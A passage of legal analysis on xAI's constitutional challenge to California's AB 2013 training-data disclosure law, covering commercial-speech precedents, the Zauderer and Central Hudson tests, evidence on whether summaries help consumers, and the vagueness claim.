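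X sued in September 2023. A district judge refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in September 2024, holding that the reports on these categories were not commercial speech. In the opinion excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges reasoned that a company would have had to recast its practices in the state's language, implicitly giving an opinion on whether and how to moderate controversial material. They acknowledged that their circuit had made exceptions to the usual definition of commercial speech, but called them limited.

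The court then applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law probably failed. The judges thought the state could have pursued its stated goal of informing consumers by requiring less, for instance by having companies say whether they moderated a category without having to define it. The parties settled in February 2025, and California agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting requirements, though the duty to post terms of service remained in force.

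xAI says AB 2013 has the same flaw, but the Ninth Circuit did not object to facts about a platform. It said that a company's existing terms and moderation policies may well be commercial speech. What it objected to was making companies reveal their opinions about those policies, in categories that the state had chosen because they were contentious. AB 2013 asks where the data came from and when the developer collected it, and lets developers use their own words.

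Two of the twelve topics resemble the disclosures in *X Corp.* more than the rest do, and xAI emphasised both in its appeal. Developers must say how their datasets further the system's intended purpose, and why they cleaned the data. Developers must give reasons for both, but a reason such as "to remove duplicates" is not a political opinion. The comparison would be much stronger if California had required developers to explain which sources they considered extremist.

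### The drug-pricing reports

The second decision, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), is much worse for xAI. In that Oregon drug-pricing case, Judges Koh and Bea disagreed about how much explanation a state can demand from a company before the explanation stops being commercial speech.

Oregon's law applies to drugs that cost at least $100 for a month's supply and rose in price by 10 percent or more in the previous year. The manufacturer has to report, among other things:

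- the price and how much it rose
- sales revenue and profit
- the costs of making, marketing and distributing the drug
- the ten highest prices paid for it in other countries
- the factors that contributed to the increase

State regulations expanded the last item into a "narrative description and explanation" of every major factor, financial or not. The drug industry focused its arguments on this requirement.

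The trial judge, Michael Mosman, held that the reports were commercial speech but that the law failed the *Central Hudson* test. The Ninth Circuit reversed him in August 2025, though Judge Lucy Koh, writing for the majority, agreed that the reports were commercial speech. She acknowledged that they don't propose a transaction, but reasoned that courts developed that traditional test for voluntary advertising and that it is a poor fit for statements the law requires companies to make. She held that the reports were commercial because they gave "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market, served consumers' interest in that information, and had no expressive meaning of their own.

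Judge Carlos Bea dissented on this point. He accepted several of the requirements, including those on prices, revenue and how long the drug had been on sale. But he considered a company's account of its pricing strategy non-commercial speech, and would have applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to disclose it.

*Stolfi* seems to strongly support California's position. If a manufacturer's explanation of its own pricing decisions is commercial speech, a developer's statement that it used licensed news articles should be too. Most of AB 2013 might survive even under Bea's approach, because he objected more to required explanations than to required facts. The two topics about purpose would be the most vulnerable.

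xAI has tried to distinguish the case. It argues that Oregon's companies report to an agency, which then publishes the information, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public themselves. There is some support for this in *Riley*, where the Supreme Court suggested that North Carolina could publish fundraisers' financial reports itself. But the Court's concern was that fundraisers had to recite the figure while asking for money. A page on a developer's website interrupts nothing. And food companies print their own labels, so a rule against direct disclosure would prove too much.

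The word "economic" in *Stolfi*'s formula may also distinguish that case from this one, since prices and profits are economic information and the sources of training data arguably aren't. The state's supporters are extending the formula when they apply it to AB 2013, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replaces "economic" with an ellipsis. This probably doesn't matter much, because ingredients aren't economic information either and the Ninth Circuit had treated other kinds of product disclosure as commercial speech before *Stolfi*.

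xAI's larger complaint is that the formula has no limit. Consumers would love to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, it told the Supreme Court, or how many hours a junior banker works at Goldman Sachs. On its reading of *Stolfi*, a state could demand all of this. But calling speech commercial doesn't make the law valid, as Mosman's ruling shows. He used the same label and struck the requirement down. xAI could fairly respond that the Ninth Circuit then reversed him, so the second stage may not be much of a limit in practice.

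### How Bernal applied these cases

Bernal followed the reasoning in *Stolfi*. He wrote that the Ninth Circuit had allowed compelled disclosures that proposed no transaction if they informed the parties to an "actual or potential" one. He found that AB 2013 did "precisely" this, because its disclosures showed the public what went into each model and so helped people decide whether to use it or rely on its output. He concluded that xAI had not shown that the law probably regulated non-commercial speech.

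He described this audience as a marketplace, though it is a stretch to call a summary commercial if its author is a student who gives away an image generator. But xAI competes for users and sells access to its models, so it is badly placed to make that argument in an as-applied challenge. *X Corp.* also suggests that price isn't decisive, since the court said that a social network's terms of service may be commercial speech even though most people use such networks for free.

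### The Supreme Court and *Stolfi*

The Supreme Court may yet change the rule that Bernal applied. In July 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told the Ninth Circuit that an application to stay *Stolfi*, meaning to suspend its effect, was pending there. That was a mistake. According to the docket, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026), the application number in the brief belongs to a request for more time to file an appeal. Justice Elena Kagan had granted it on January 12. (The case has a new name because Oregon has a new official in charge.)

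The drug industry's February 20 petition asking the Court to hear the case was pending. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026) summarises the question as whether a reporting requirement gets only intermediate scrutiny, and passes it, whenever it aims to correct "product-specific" gaps in what buyers know. PhRMA (2026), the trade association that brought the case, argued in its reply that Oregon demands internal pricing strategies and profit margins, and that these aren't information about a transaction.

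On June 22 the justices asked the federal government for its views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, notes that they do this in only about a dozen cases a term and quotes an estimate that they later hear 70 to 75 percent of those cases. That looks high, and the figure may be closer to how often they follow the government's advice, which is frequently to turn the case down. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group that wants the Oregon law struck down. Scherer (2026), in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, reports that legal experts expect any ruling to matter beyond the drug industry.

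The request left *Stolfi* in force. If the Court reversed because it agreed with Bea that a company's explanation of its prices isn't commercial speech, AB 2013 could survive with little change. If it instead adopted xAI's definition, under which only speech proposing a transaction is commercial, California would have to rely on *NIFLA*'s sentence about commercial products.

### California's climate disclosure laws

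The Ninth Circuit has also considered disclosures about a whole company. California's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, including those of their suppliers and customers. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change and what they are doing about them.

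The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business groups challenged both laws as compelled speech, citing *NIFLA* repeatedly, as xAI does. A district judge treated the reports as commercial speech and declined to block either law in August 2025. On November 18, 2025, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force. It heard argument in January 2026.

The judges gave no reasons for the November order. They may have preferred numbers to narratives, which would fit Bea's dissent and help California defend most of AB 2013. But urgency could also explain why they treated the two reporting requirements differently, since companies faced a January 1 deadline under SB 261 and had until later in 2026 to file their first emissions reports.

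The climate reports are further from ordinary commercial speech than AB 2013's summary, because they don't describe anything a customer can buy. A final ruling that they are commercial would strongly support California's defense against xAI. A ruling that they aren't would weaken that defense less, since the state could still argue that AB 2013's summary is about a product, Grok, while the climate reports are about a company's exposure to climate change.

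### Five disclosures compared

All of the following statements concern something people can choose to buy or use, and none of them proposes a transaction. They differ mainly in how much of the company's own opinion the state demands. The last comes from a hypothetical law that would make developers state whether their models lean left or right.

| Required statement | What the company has to say | Probable label in the Ninth Circuit |
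| --- | --- | --- |
| Ingredient label | Facts about the contents | Commercial |
| Drug-price report | Figures, and reasons for a price increase | Commercial under *Stolfi*, though Bea would exclude the reasons |
| Training-data summary | Mostly facts, with brief statements of purpose | Probably commercial |
| Content-moderation report | How it defines and handles categories such as hate speech | Not commercial under *X Corp.* |
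| Statement of a model's political bias | A judgement about politics | Probably not commercial |

Ingredient labels are a problem for xAI because its narrow definition of commercial speech seems to exclude them. The company could answer that a label is part of an offer for sale because it is on the packet when the shopper decides to buy, while AB 2013's summary can appear on any page of a website. But then California could fix the law by requiring the summary on the page where people subscribe to Grok. That would be more intrusive for xAI, so it would be odd if it made the law easier to defend.

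xAI's concerns would be justified for the statement about political bias. To say that a model leans left, a developer has to decide what counts as the centre, which people dispute as fiercely as the definition of hate speech. A law could avoid requiring that judgment by making developers publish their models' answers to a fixed set of questions. The answers would be facts, but the state would have chosen the questions, and therefore the issues on which models had to look balanced. xAI already tests its models for political bias and publishes results in its model cards, the documents that describe how each model performs. A company that volunteers such information still has a right to object if the state dictates the terms.

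If California amended AB 2013 to require developers to disclose the proportions of conservative and liberal news sources in their data, developers would have to classify each newspaper by its politics. The current law requires nothing similar.

xAI could also compare its models to a newspaper. A newspaper is a product too, and its readers might like a high-level summary of its sources. Courts would be very suspicious of a law that required one, because a newspaper's choice of sources is part of its editorial judgement. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the way social media companies select and arrange other people's posts as a similar kind of expression. If choosing training data is also editorial, an ingredient label is the wrong analogy for the required summary.

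xAI cites *Moody* but hasn't developed this argument, and its own evidence gets in the way. To prove that it has trade secrets, it told Bernal that it selects data to make Grok perform better than its competitors. That is how a manufacturer talks about ingredients. An editor would be expected to say something about the message.

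## Which free-speech test applies and whether the law passes it

If the summary that AB 2013 requires is commercial speech, the law doesn't have to satisfy strict scrutiny, but it still has to pass either the *Central Hudson* or the *Zauderer* test. The Supreme Court developed both tests in the 1980s, in cases about advertisements. Neither case involved a requirement that a company publish something whether or not the company advertised.

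### Where the two tests came from

*Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) concerned New York's ban on advertisements by electric utilities that encouraged people to use electricity. The Supreme Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban served it. But the Court struck down the ban because it also stopped utilities from promoting heat pumps and other efficient devices that might have reduced energy use, and so suppressed more speech than the goal required. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the Court relaxed the last part of the test to require a reasonable fit between a state's rule and its goal, rather than the least restrictive rule possible.

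*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device. His ad said they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because the information benefits customers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving facts out.

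| | *Zauderer* | *Central Hudson* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech covered | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | Other commercial speech that is lawful and not misleading |
| State's interest | Substantial, which the Ninth Circuit has read as more than trivial | Substantial |
| Connection to the interest | Reasonably related | Directly advances it |
| Limit on the law | Neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | Not more extensive than necessary |

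LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, describes *Central Hudson* as a form of "heightened" scrutiny that laws can survive. Courts uphold most disclosure laws once they decide that *Zauderer* applies.

### Whether *Zauderer* covers more than misleading advertising

xAI says it doesn't. In its brief to the Supreme Court in the Oregon drug-pricing case, the company reasoned that a state may ban misleading advertisements altogether, so making an advertiser add the missing fact is a milder use of a power the state already has. California has no power to ban a truthful description of Grok's training data. On xAI's view, it therefore can't rely on *Zauderer* to require one. Business groups made a similar argument before xAI sued. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), supporting X in its challenge to California's social media law, complained of a trend of courts "misapplying" the test.

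The Supreme Court has never clearly settled the question. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points to *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Court cited *Zauderer* for required explanations of content moderation, which are unrelated to deceptive advertising. But the justices sent those cases back without deciding whether the requirements were valid, so the citation is only a hint.

Under binding Ninth Circuit precedent, *Zauderer* can apply to a disclosure law even when no business has misled its customers. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the city required shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation from mobile phones. No shop had misled anyone, but the court still applied *Zauderer* and upheld the denial of an injunction. A larger panel applied the same rule that year in *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco*. xAI's January motion cites *CTIA* only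 on irreparable harm.

xAI has a better argument if it gives up the claim about deception and says that *Zauderer* is limited to advertising and labels. It quotes *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to apply the test to companies' reports on minerals from a war zone. A year earlier, the same court had applied it to country-of-origin labels on meat, which corrected no deception. The difference was that the mineral reports were neither advertisements nor labels, and AB 2013's summary isn't either.

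*CTIA* and *American Beverage* don't resolve that argument, because they concerned notices in shops and warnings on advertisements. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology overstates its case when it calls the precedent "unambiguous", but it does cite one case that gives some support for applying *Zauderer* where nobody is advertising. In *Environmental Defense Center v. EPA* (2003), the Ninth Circuit upheld a rule requiring storm-sewer operators to tell the public how to dispose of toxic materials safely.

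xAI objects to *Central Hudson* as well. It told the Supreme Court that using the test for required disclosures is a "category error", because the Court designed it for restrictions on speech. If Oregon had banned drug companies from explaining their prices, xAI added, judges would surely have applied strict scrutiny, so they should do the same when a state demands the explanation. It relied on *Riley*, the case about charity fundraisers, for the idea that compelled speech and compelled silence are equivalent. But the sentence it quotes limits that equivalence to "fully protected expression", which commercial speech is not.

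### Why Judge Bernal chose *Central Hudson*

Bernal wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the required disclosures factual, uncontroversial, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome, as *Zauderer* requires, but he declined to apply that test. In the passage The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, he explained that the Supreme Court had rarely used the test outside misleading advertising. He cited *Milavetz v. United States* (2010), in which the Court applied *Zauderer* to bankruptcy lawyers' advertisements but noted that it had used *Central Hudson* for advertising that was not inherently misleading. He thought AB 2013 was even further from *Zauderer*'s original setting.

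This is hard to reconcile with *CTIA*, in which the Ninth Circuit had already rejected a deception requirement, because a district judge has to follow the Ninth Circuit. The judge may have had *Stolfi* in mind, in which the Ninth Circuit had recently applied *Central Hudson* to Oregon's drug-price reports.

Bernal also wrote that xAI itself had "contended" for *Zauderer*. In its motion, xAI never cites *Zauderer*. It asks for strict scrutiny and argues that AB 2013 would fail intermediate scrutiny too. A company attacking a law would have little reason to ask for the test that the law is most likely to pass. PPC Land repeats Bernal's statement and wrongly calls *Zauderer* the stricter test.

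Bernal may have confused the parties, or xAI may have discussed *Zauderer* in its February 9 reply to argue that AB 2013 failed even that test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told the Ninth Circuit that xAI had "dropped" an argument that the disclosures were not factual and uncontroversial. Those terms come from *Zauderer*, so xAI had probably argued about the test at some stage, which gives some support to the second explanation.

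California argued for *Central Hudson* in the trial court, according to PPC Land. But on appeal, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, it wants a more lenient "rational basis" review, which in this context means *Zauderer*. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends free speech against governments, also supports the state. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it says governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate information about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit can adopt that view and still affirm Bernal's order, because an appeals court may uphold a correct result for a different reason.

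### Whether AB 2013 would pass *Zauderer*

The required information is mostly factual, such as whether a developer bought data and when it started collecting it. xAI would also write the summary itself, rather than publish a warning that the government drafted, so it could explain any bare fact that might mislead readers.

"Uncontroversial" is harder to define. Training on copyrighted books is highly controversial, and a developer that admits to it may be sued. But the Ninth Circuit has looked at whether a company must take sides in a political dispute or repeat a claim that reputable scientists reject. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), it refused to apply *Zauderer* to a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer. There is no similar dispute about whether Alder, the invented chatbot developer,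 licensed 14 million articles. People disagree about whether developers should use copyrighted material without permission, but AB 2013 doesn't require Alder to give an opinion on that.

A disclosure rule is unduly burdensome if it discourages protected speech. In *NIFLA*, a case about pregnancy clinics, the Supreme Court gave the example of an unlicensed clinic with a billboard reading "Choose Life." Part of the California law in that case would have required the clinic to surround those two words with a 29-word government notice in as many as 13 languages. AB 2013 imposes no similar requirement on xAI's advertisements, because xAI can post the summary on a separate page.

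xAI's complaint called the burden "onerous and economically devastating". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that the company never explained what the burden was or how it would discourage speech. That is a little unfair, because xAI did describe the work of cataloguing old datasets and the loss of its secrets. But those are mainly costs to a business, and the takings claim already covers the second.

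xAI's motion contains a better argument about speech, though it appears in the section on vagueness. Developers might drop datasets that they fear California would consider biased, and their models would then produce different answers. If xAI could show that it had done this, it would have evidence that the law affects expression. So far it has offered a prediction.

### Which interests California can rely on

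Legislators wanted AB 2013 to help consumers compare AI systems and decide which to trust. California emphasises the same purpose on appeal. In a July brief quoted by MLex, it told the Ninth Circuit that the disclosures "will help consumers decide" between models.

That purpose has a legal weakness that courts call the "consumer curiosity" problem. *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996) concerned a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont argued that consumers wanted to know about the hormone, but didn't claim that the milk was unsafe. The federal appeals court in New York held that curiosity alone was not a strong enough interest to justify the requirement.

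xAI argues that "consumer transparency" is the same thing under another name. If the state's goal is to inform people, every disclosure law achieves it by definition, and *Central Hudson* stops nothing. Brett Kavanaugh made this point in the meat-label case in 2014, before he joined the Supreme Court, and xAI quotes him. But Kavanaugh voted to uphold those labels, because he found a substantial interest in the long history of government support for American farmers. California therefore doesn't lose if curiosity is insufficient. It has to identify something that the information is for.

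Bernal left this open. He acknowledged the rule about curiosity but wrote that the lawsuit may show that California's interests are "not limited to transparency for its own sake". Legislative staff mentioned several other interests in 2024, and each has some connection to the twelve topics:

| Interest | What developers must disclose | What the law doesn't ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Whether the data includes personal information, and why the developer cleaned it | Whose information it is, or whether the model can repeat it |
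| Copyright | Whether any data is protected, and whether the developer bought or licensed it | Which works, or whether the developer had permission |
| Bias | Sources and types of data | Which groups of people are missing |
| Illegal material | Sources, and the purpose of any cleaning | Whether the datasets contain any |

These interests are more serious than consumers' curiosity about milk. The Supreme Court and other courts have repeatedly accepted privacy and child protection as substantial interests. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that bias is a technical problem, which xAI wrongly treats as a political one. For example, a model that predicts traffic from weekday journeys will be wrong about weekends.

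Under *Central Hudson*, however, judges consider the interests the state itself puts forward and may not substitute other possible justifications, as the Supreme Court said in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993). A supporter's brief therefore can't add to the state's interests, though it can explain them. For that reason, the group's suggestion that summaries might reveal whether developers used data linked to "AI psychosis" is of limited use. It is also of limited use because none of the twelve topics mentions AI psychosis.

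### Whether the summaries help people choose

xAI says consumers judge a model by its answers. Its motion argues that most of them lack the expertise to learn anything from a list of datasets, and that test results are more useful. xAI publishes such results in its model cards.

Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information, but this answers only the extreme version of xAI's argument. *Edenfield* requires a state to show that the harm it describes is real and that its rule will materially reduce that harm. California might not meet that test if only a few experts can use the information.

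Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology gives examples of people who would benefit:

- Someone who needs a system that handles images and audio as well as text could check what kinds of data the developer used.
- A hospital could consider whether a model creates problems under medical privacy law.
- A financial adviser could ask whether a model has absorbed inside information that the adviser may not lawfully use.
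- A company could assess its risk of copyright liability.

The first is the weakest, because a product page already says whether a chatbot accepts images. The other three describe real needs, but a high-level summary would barely meet them. Almost every developer will say that its data includes personal information and copyrighted material, and AB 2013 doesn't require developers to address inside information. A hospital or an investment firm would have to ask the developer directly, which a large customer can usually do without a statute.

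To answer the takings claim, California says that a summary can be too general to reveal a secret. This creates a difficulty for its whole defense, because a more general summary tells consumers less. xAI's position is also difficult. Its motion attacks "an exhaustive list of the raw datasets", which the law doesn't clearly require, and argues that such a list would be worthless to customers but extremely valuable to competitors. Both claims could be true, since competitors know more about training models, but xAI would need evidence.

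Test results also can't always replace information about training data, because the test questions may have leaked into that data. CAIDP and a group of AI researchers list this leakage, called benchmark contamination, among the problems that undisclosed data can conceal, according to MLex's summary of their brief. CAIDP adds that removing dangerous material from training data is probably the best safeguard against a model that helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon, and outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so. AB 2013 would help only a little. It requires developers to state why they cleaned their data, so a developer that removed such material might say so, but it could also write "to improve quality".

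The summaries probably help most with a simpler decision about privacy. From one line in a high-level summary, a person can learn that a company trains on users' conversations, which benchmark scores would not show. They can then choose not to type anything private, or look for a setting that prevents such training.

### Studies of disclosure

Nobody appears to have tested whether AB 2013 summaries change what people do. The available research concerns other disclosures, and some findings support xAI while others support California.

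Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites Erlei and colleagues' *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), which describes "severe buyer-supplier market asymmetries" in AI. The title refers to used cars, which buyers become reluctant to buy when they can't tell good ones from bad. The researchers simulated a market in which people decided whether to rely on AI systems of differing quality. They varied how many of the systems were bad and how much participants knew, then compared people's choices with a perfectly rational decision-maker's. Hidden quality discouraged people from using AI, and partial disclosure could improve their decisions.

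The experiment supports California's claim that incomplete information can be worth having. But the researchers could work out the rational choice only because they knew how the information related to quality. That relationship is mostly unknown for the topics AB 2013 covers. For example, a system trained on 20 trillion tokens is not necessarily better than one trained on 10 trillion.

Research on online contracts supports xAI's position. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. An AB 2013 summary is shorter than most licences, but xAI put its own at the end of a document about catastrophic risks, where few customers will look.

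Food labels have done better. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) combined 60 studies and found that labels reduced calorie intake by 6.6 percent and total fat intake by 10.6 percent. Manufacturers also changed their recipes, and the artificial trans fat in their products fell by 64.3 percent, although that figure comes from only three studies. If AB 2013 works, it may change developers' behavior in a similar way, by leading them to avoid data they would be embarrassed to describe. California might hesitate to make this argument in court, because xAI accuses the state of trying to influence the output of its models.

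A food label gives numbers that shoppers can compare, such as grams of fat. The published AI summaries contain almost no such numbers. Their main readers so far have been journalists and researchers, like the newsletter writer who noticed Anthropic's implausible figure for the size of its data. These readers can inform many consumers who never open the summaries, so low readership wouldn't prove that the law is useless.

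### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

The supporters' most serious example is child sexual abuse material. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory investigated LAION-5B, a public index of more than 5 billion links to captioned images. Developers had used parts of it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material and used software to find other likely cases. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and child-protection organisations confirmed many of them.

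LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled the index, took it offline in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from its partner organisations. Models already trained on the old version remained in circulation.

The Assembly committee's staff mentioned scraped images of child abuse in their April 2024 analysis, so California's legislators knew about this kind of problem. The state can therefore present addressing it as a purpose of the law rather than a justification invented for the lawsuit.

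The episode also shows why the level of detail in a summary matters. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because it was public, and people could connect his findings to Stable Diffusion because they knew what its developers had used. A parent or a school could have made the same connection from a summary that named LAION-5B, but not from one that said "publicly available images." If California accepts summaries that don't name datasets, it gives up most of this benefit.

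Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which found 3,440 realistic AI-generated videos of child abuse, an increase of 26,362 percent from 2024, which implies it found 13 that year. The figures show that the harm is growing quickly, but they don't show how many of the videos came from models trained on illegal images, and some offenders modify ordinary models after release.

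### Whether a narrower law would do

xAI argues that AB 2013 is "more extensive than necessary", a phrase it takes from the opinion by Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Judge Milan Smith was applying strict scrutiny there. Under *Central Hudson* a reasonable fit is enough, so California may require somewhat more than the bare minimum.

The arguments in the case suggest several narrower laws:

- California could require test results instead of information about training. This would address performance, but not privacy or copyright.
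- It could have developers report to a regulator in confidence. That would protect secrets and might help with illegal material, but consumers would learn nothing.
- It could let developers redact trade secrets, as SB 53 does. Most of the yes-or-no answers would survive, though a developer might redact every source.
- It could cover only models that many people still use. xAI complains that the law reaches every model released since 2022, and a summary of an abandoned model does little for someone choosing a chatbot today.

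The last two alternatives are the most promising for xAI. Each would keep most of the law's benefits, and the California legislature has already included a redaction clause in SB 53. The state could reply that AB 2013 already protects secrets by requiring only a high-level summary. Old models also account for only a small part of the law's burden, and they matter less with every new release.

Evidence on this point can decide a case, as it did in *American Beverage*. San Francisco required health warnings covering 20 percent of each advertisement for sugary drinks. The record suggested that a warning half that size would work as well, so the Ninth Circuit found the larger one unduly burdensome, even under *Zauderer*. xAI would have a similar argument if it could show that consumers learn as much from six of the topics as from all twelve.

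### A "distinct possibility" of winning

Bernal concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson* but had not shown that it was likely to. He thought further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use for important decisions, or that the law is broader than its goal requires, but he found the information before him "insufficient" to decide.

That reasoning gives xAI an argument on appeal because, as Bernal himself said, the state has to justify the law under *Central Hudson*. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), a free-speech case about online pornography, the Supreme Court applied the government's burden of proof at the preliminary stage too. It left an injunction in place because the government had not shown that filtering software, a less restrictive alternative, would be less effective. xAI could argue that if nobody yet knows whether AB 2013 goes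 too far, California has not met its burden.

California's best answer is that it doesn't need much evidence. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's law without data showing that price reports lower drug prices and relied partly on common sense, as xAI complains. *Ashcroft*, by contrast, involved strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove much more. If the judges apply *Zauderer*, the law needs only a reasonable connection to the state's goal, although the state must still show that the law's burden is justified.

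A "distinct possibility" might also qualify as "serious questions", the Ninth Circuit's lower standard for an injunction. But xAI's motion doesn't cite *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), the leading case on that standard. The standard also requires the balance of hardships to tip sharply in xAI's favor, which xAI would struggle to show because it has already published a summary.

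The publicized outside briefs all support the state. Besides the groups already mentioned, the Open Markets Institute (2026) announced joining one. The Knight Institute argues that AB 2013 advances the state's interest in informing users and doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. Published accounts of the appeal mention no outside group on xAI's side, so the closest equivalent to a supporting brief is the Chamber of Commerce's arguments from the *X Corp.* case.

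If the case returns to Bernal, both sides could produce better evidence. Researchers could give half of a group the AB 2013 summaries, ask everyone to choose between chatbots for a particular task, and see whether those with the summaries chose differently or better. California could call as witnesses hospital buyers, teachers or journalists who had used a summary. xAI could document its compliance costs or name a dataset it had avoided because of the law. The state would also have to explain how much detail it expects, because no one can measure the benefit or burden of a summary until that is clear.

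## Whether the law is too vague to obey

xAI's third claim is that developers can't tell what AB 2013 requires. Under the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, a court can block a vague law even if the state could have required the same thing in clearer words.

### The rule against vague laws

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people of ordinary intelligence can't tell what it requires, or if it sets so few limits that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way that was "annoying" to passers-by. The Court would have accepted an imprecise standard that people could understand, but it found that the ordinance set no standard at all because different things annoy different people.

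Courts tolerate more vagueness in some laws than in others, and two distinctions the Supreme Court drew in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) favor California. The Court upheld a licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It said business regulations can be less precise because companies can study the law in advance and ask officials what it means. It also tolerated more vagueness in laws with civil penalties.

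Courts demand more precision when a law affects speech, because people unsure of what it prohibits may avoid saying lawful things. xAI cites *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012) for this point. In that case, the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings against television networks over brief swearing and nudity, because the commission had tightened its policy only after the broadcasts and so had not given the networks fair notice.

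The concern that an unclear ban makes people say less doesn't fit AB 2013 well, because the law requires developers to publish information. If that duty is unclear, it should lead them to disclose more than they have to. xAI predicted this, but the summaries from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are all short and general.

California's overall reply, in a February brief quoted by MLex, was that the statute gives "sufficient guidance about what must be disclosed". Judge Bernal held only that xAI had not shown it would probably win, and he left several of the company's objections for later.

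### "Dataset" and "data point"

AB 2013 defines neither term. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI asks in its complaint whether a developer can give "the Internet" as a source or must list sources such as court websites and the Library of Congress. In its motion, xAI added that "data point" might mean every byte.

Bernal was not persuaded that "dataset" is too vague. In the passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, he observed that xAI used the word with ease throughout its complaint and had not alleged that the industry finds it ambiguous. Because AB 2013 regulates specialists, a term can be clear enough if developers understand it, even if the general public doesn't. xAI had also defined datasets broadly in its motion, as collections of stored information used to develop and train generative AI.

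Still, people can use the word "dataset" comfortably without agreeing on what counts as one. Alder, the invented chatbot developer, trained on a crawl of 2 billion web pages. That is one dataset if the term means whatever a developer stores together, but millions if each website is a separate dataset. The choice doesn't change the total number of pages, but it could determine whether "public websites" is an adequate answer to the question about sources.

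The total depends on what counts as a "data point." If Alder's 14 million newspaper articles average 1,000 tokens each, they contain 14 million data points counted by article or 14 billion counted by token. A developer can easily solve this problem by stating which unit it is using. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave their totals in tokens, although the word doesn't appear in the statute. That is some evidence that developers can agree on a sensible reading without a definition.

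### 100 words or 100 pages

xAI's strongest objection is to the term "high-level summary". The company told Bernal that it had no way to know whether its summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. It gave the example of topic 2, which asks how the datasets further the system's purpose. xAI could write that the data makes its models more effective, or it could explain how it values each dataset, which would reveal its strategy. It also asked whether "yes" is a complete answer to the question about copyright, though a question that begins with "whether" seems to invite one.

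Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but thought the "precise list" of topics after it solved the problem. This only partly answers xAI, because the list specifies which subjects a developer must cover but not how much detail to give on the most sensitive ones. For the sources of its data, Alder could write "licensed publishers" or name every newspaper in the Ledger West chain.

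The permission to use ranges and the bill's history both suggest that the law calls for a short disclosure, but neither makes clear whether a developer has to name its suppliers.

Eight days after Bernal's order, the Ninth Circuit found another California law too vague in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). A trade group of internet companies had challenged a children's privacy law that barred businesses from using a child's personal information in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. California gave examples such as connecting a child with an abuser. The judges replied that these were extreme cases and that the law gave no guidance on harder ones such as lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings.

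The state had also argued that "best interests of children", another phrase in that law, has an established meaning in family courts. The Ninth Circuit answered that a family judge applies the phrase to one child after hearing the facts, but a website would have to apply it in advance to every child who might visit.

xAI can use this decision to argue that a familiar phrase may be too vague in a new setting, and that a few easy examples don't rescue it. But the children's law required companies to make contestable judgements about harm. AB 2013 mostly requires facts that a developer already knows or can look up, and the uncertainty is about how many of them to publish. Courts may be more forgiving of that, particularly since AB 2013 forbids no business practice except offering a system without the summary.

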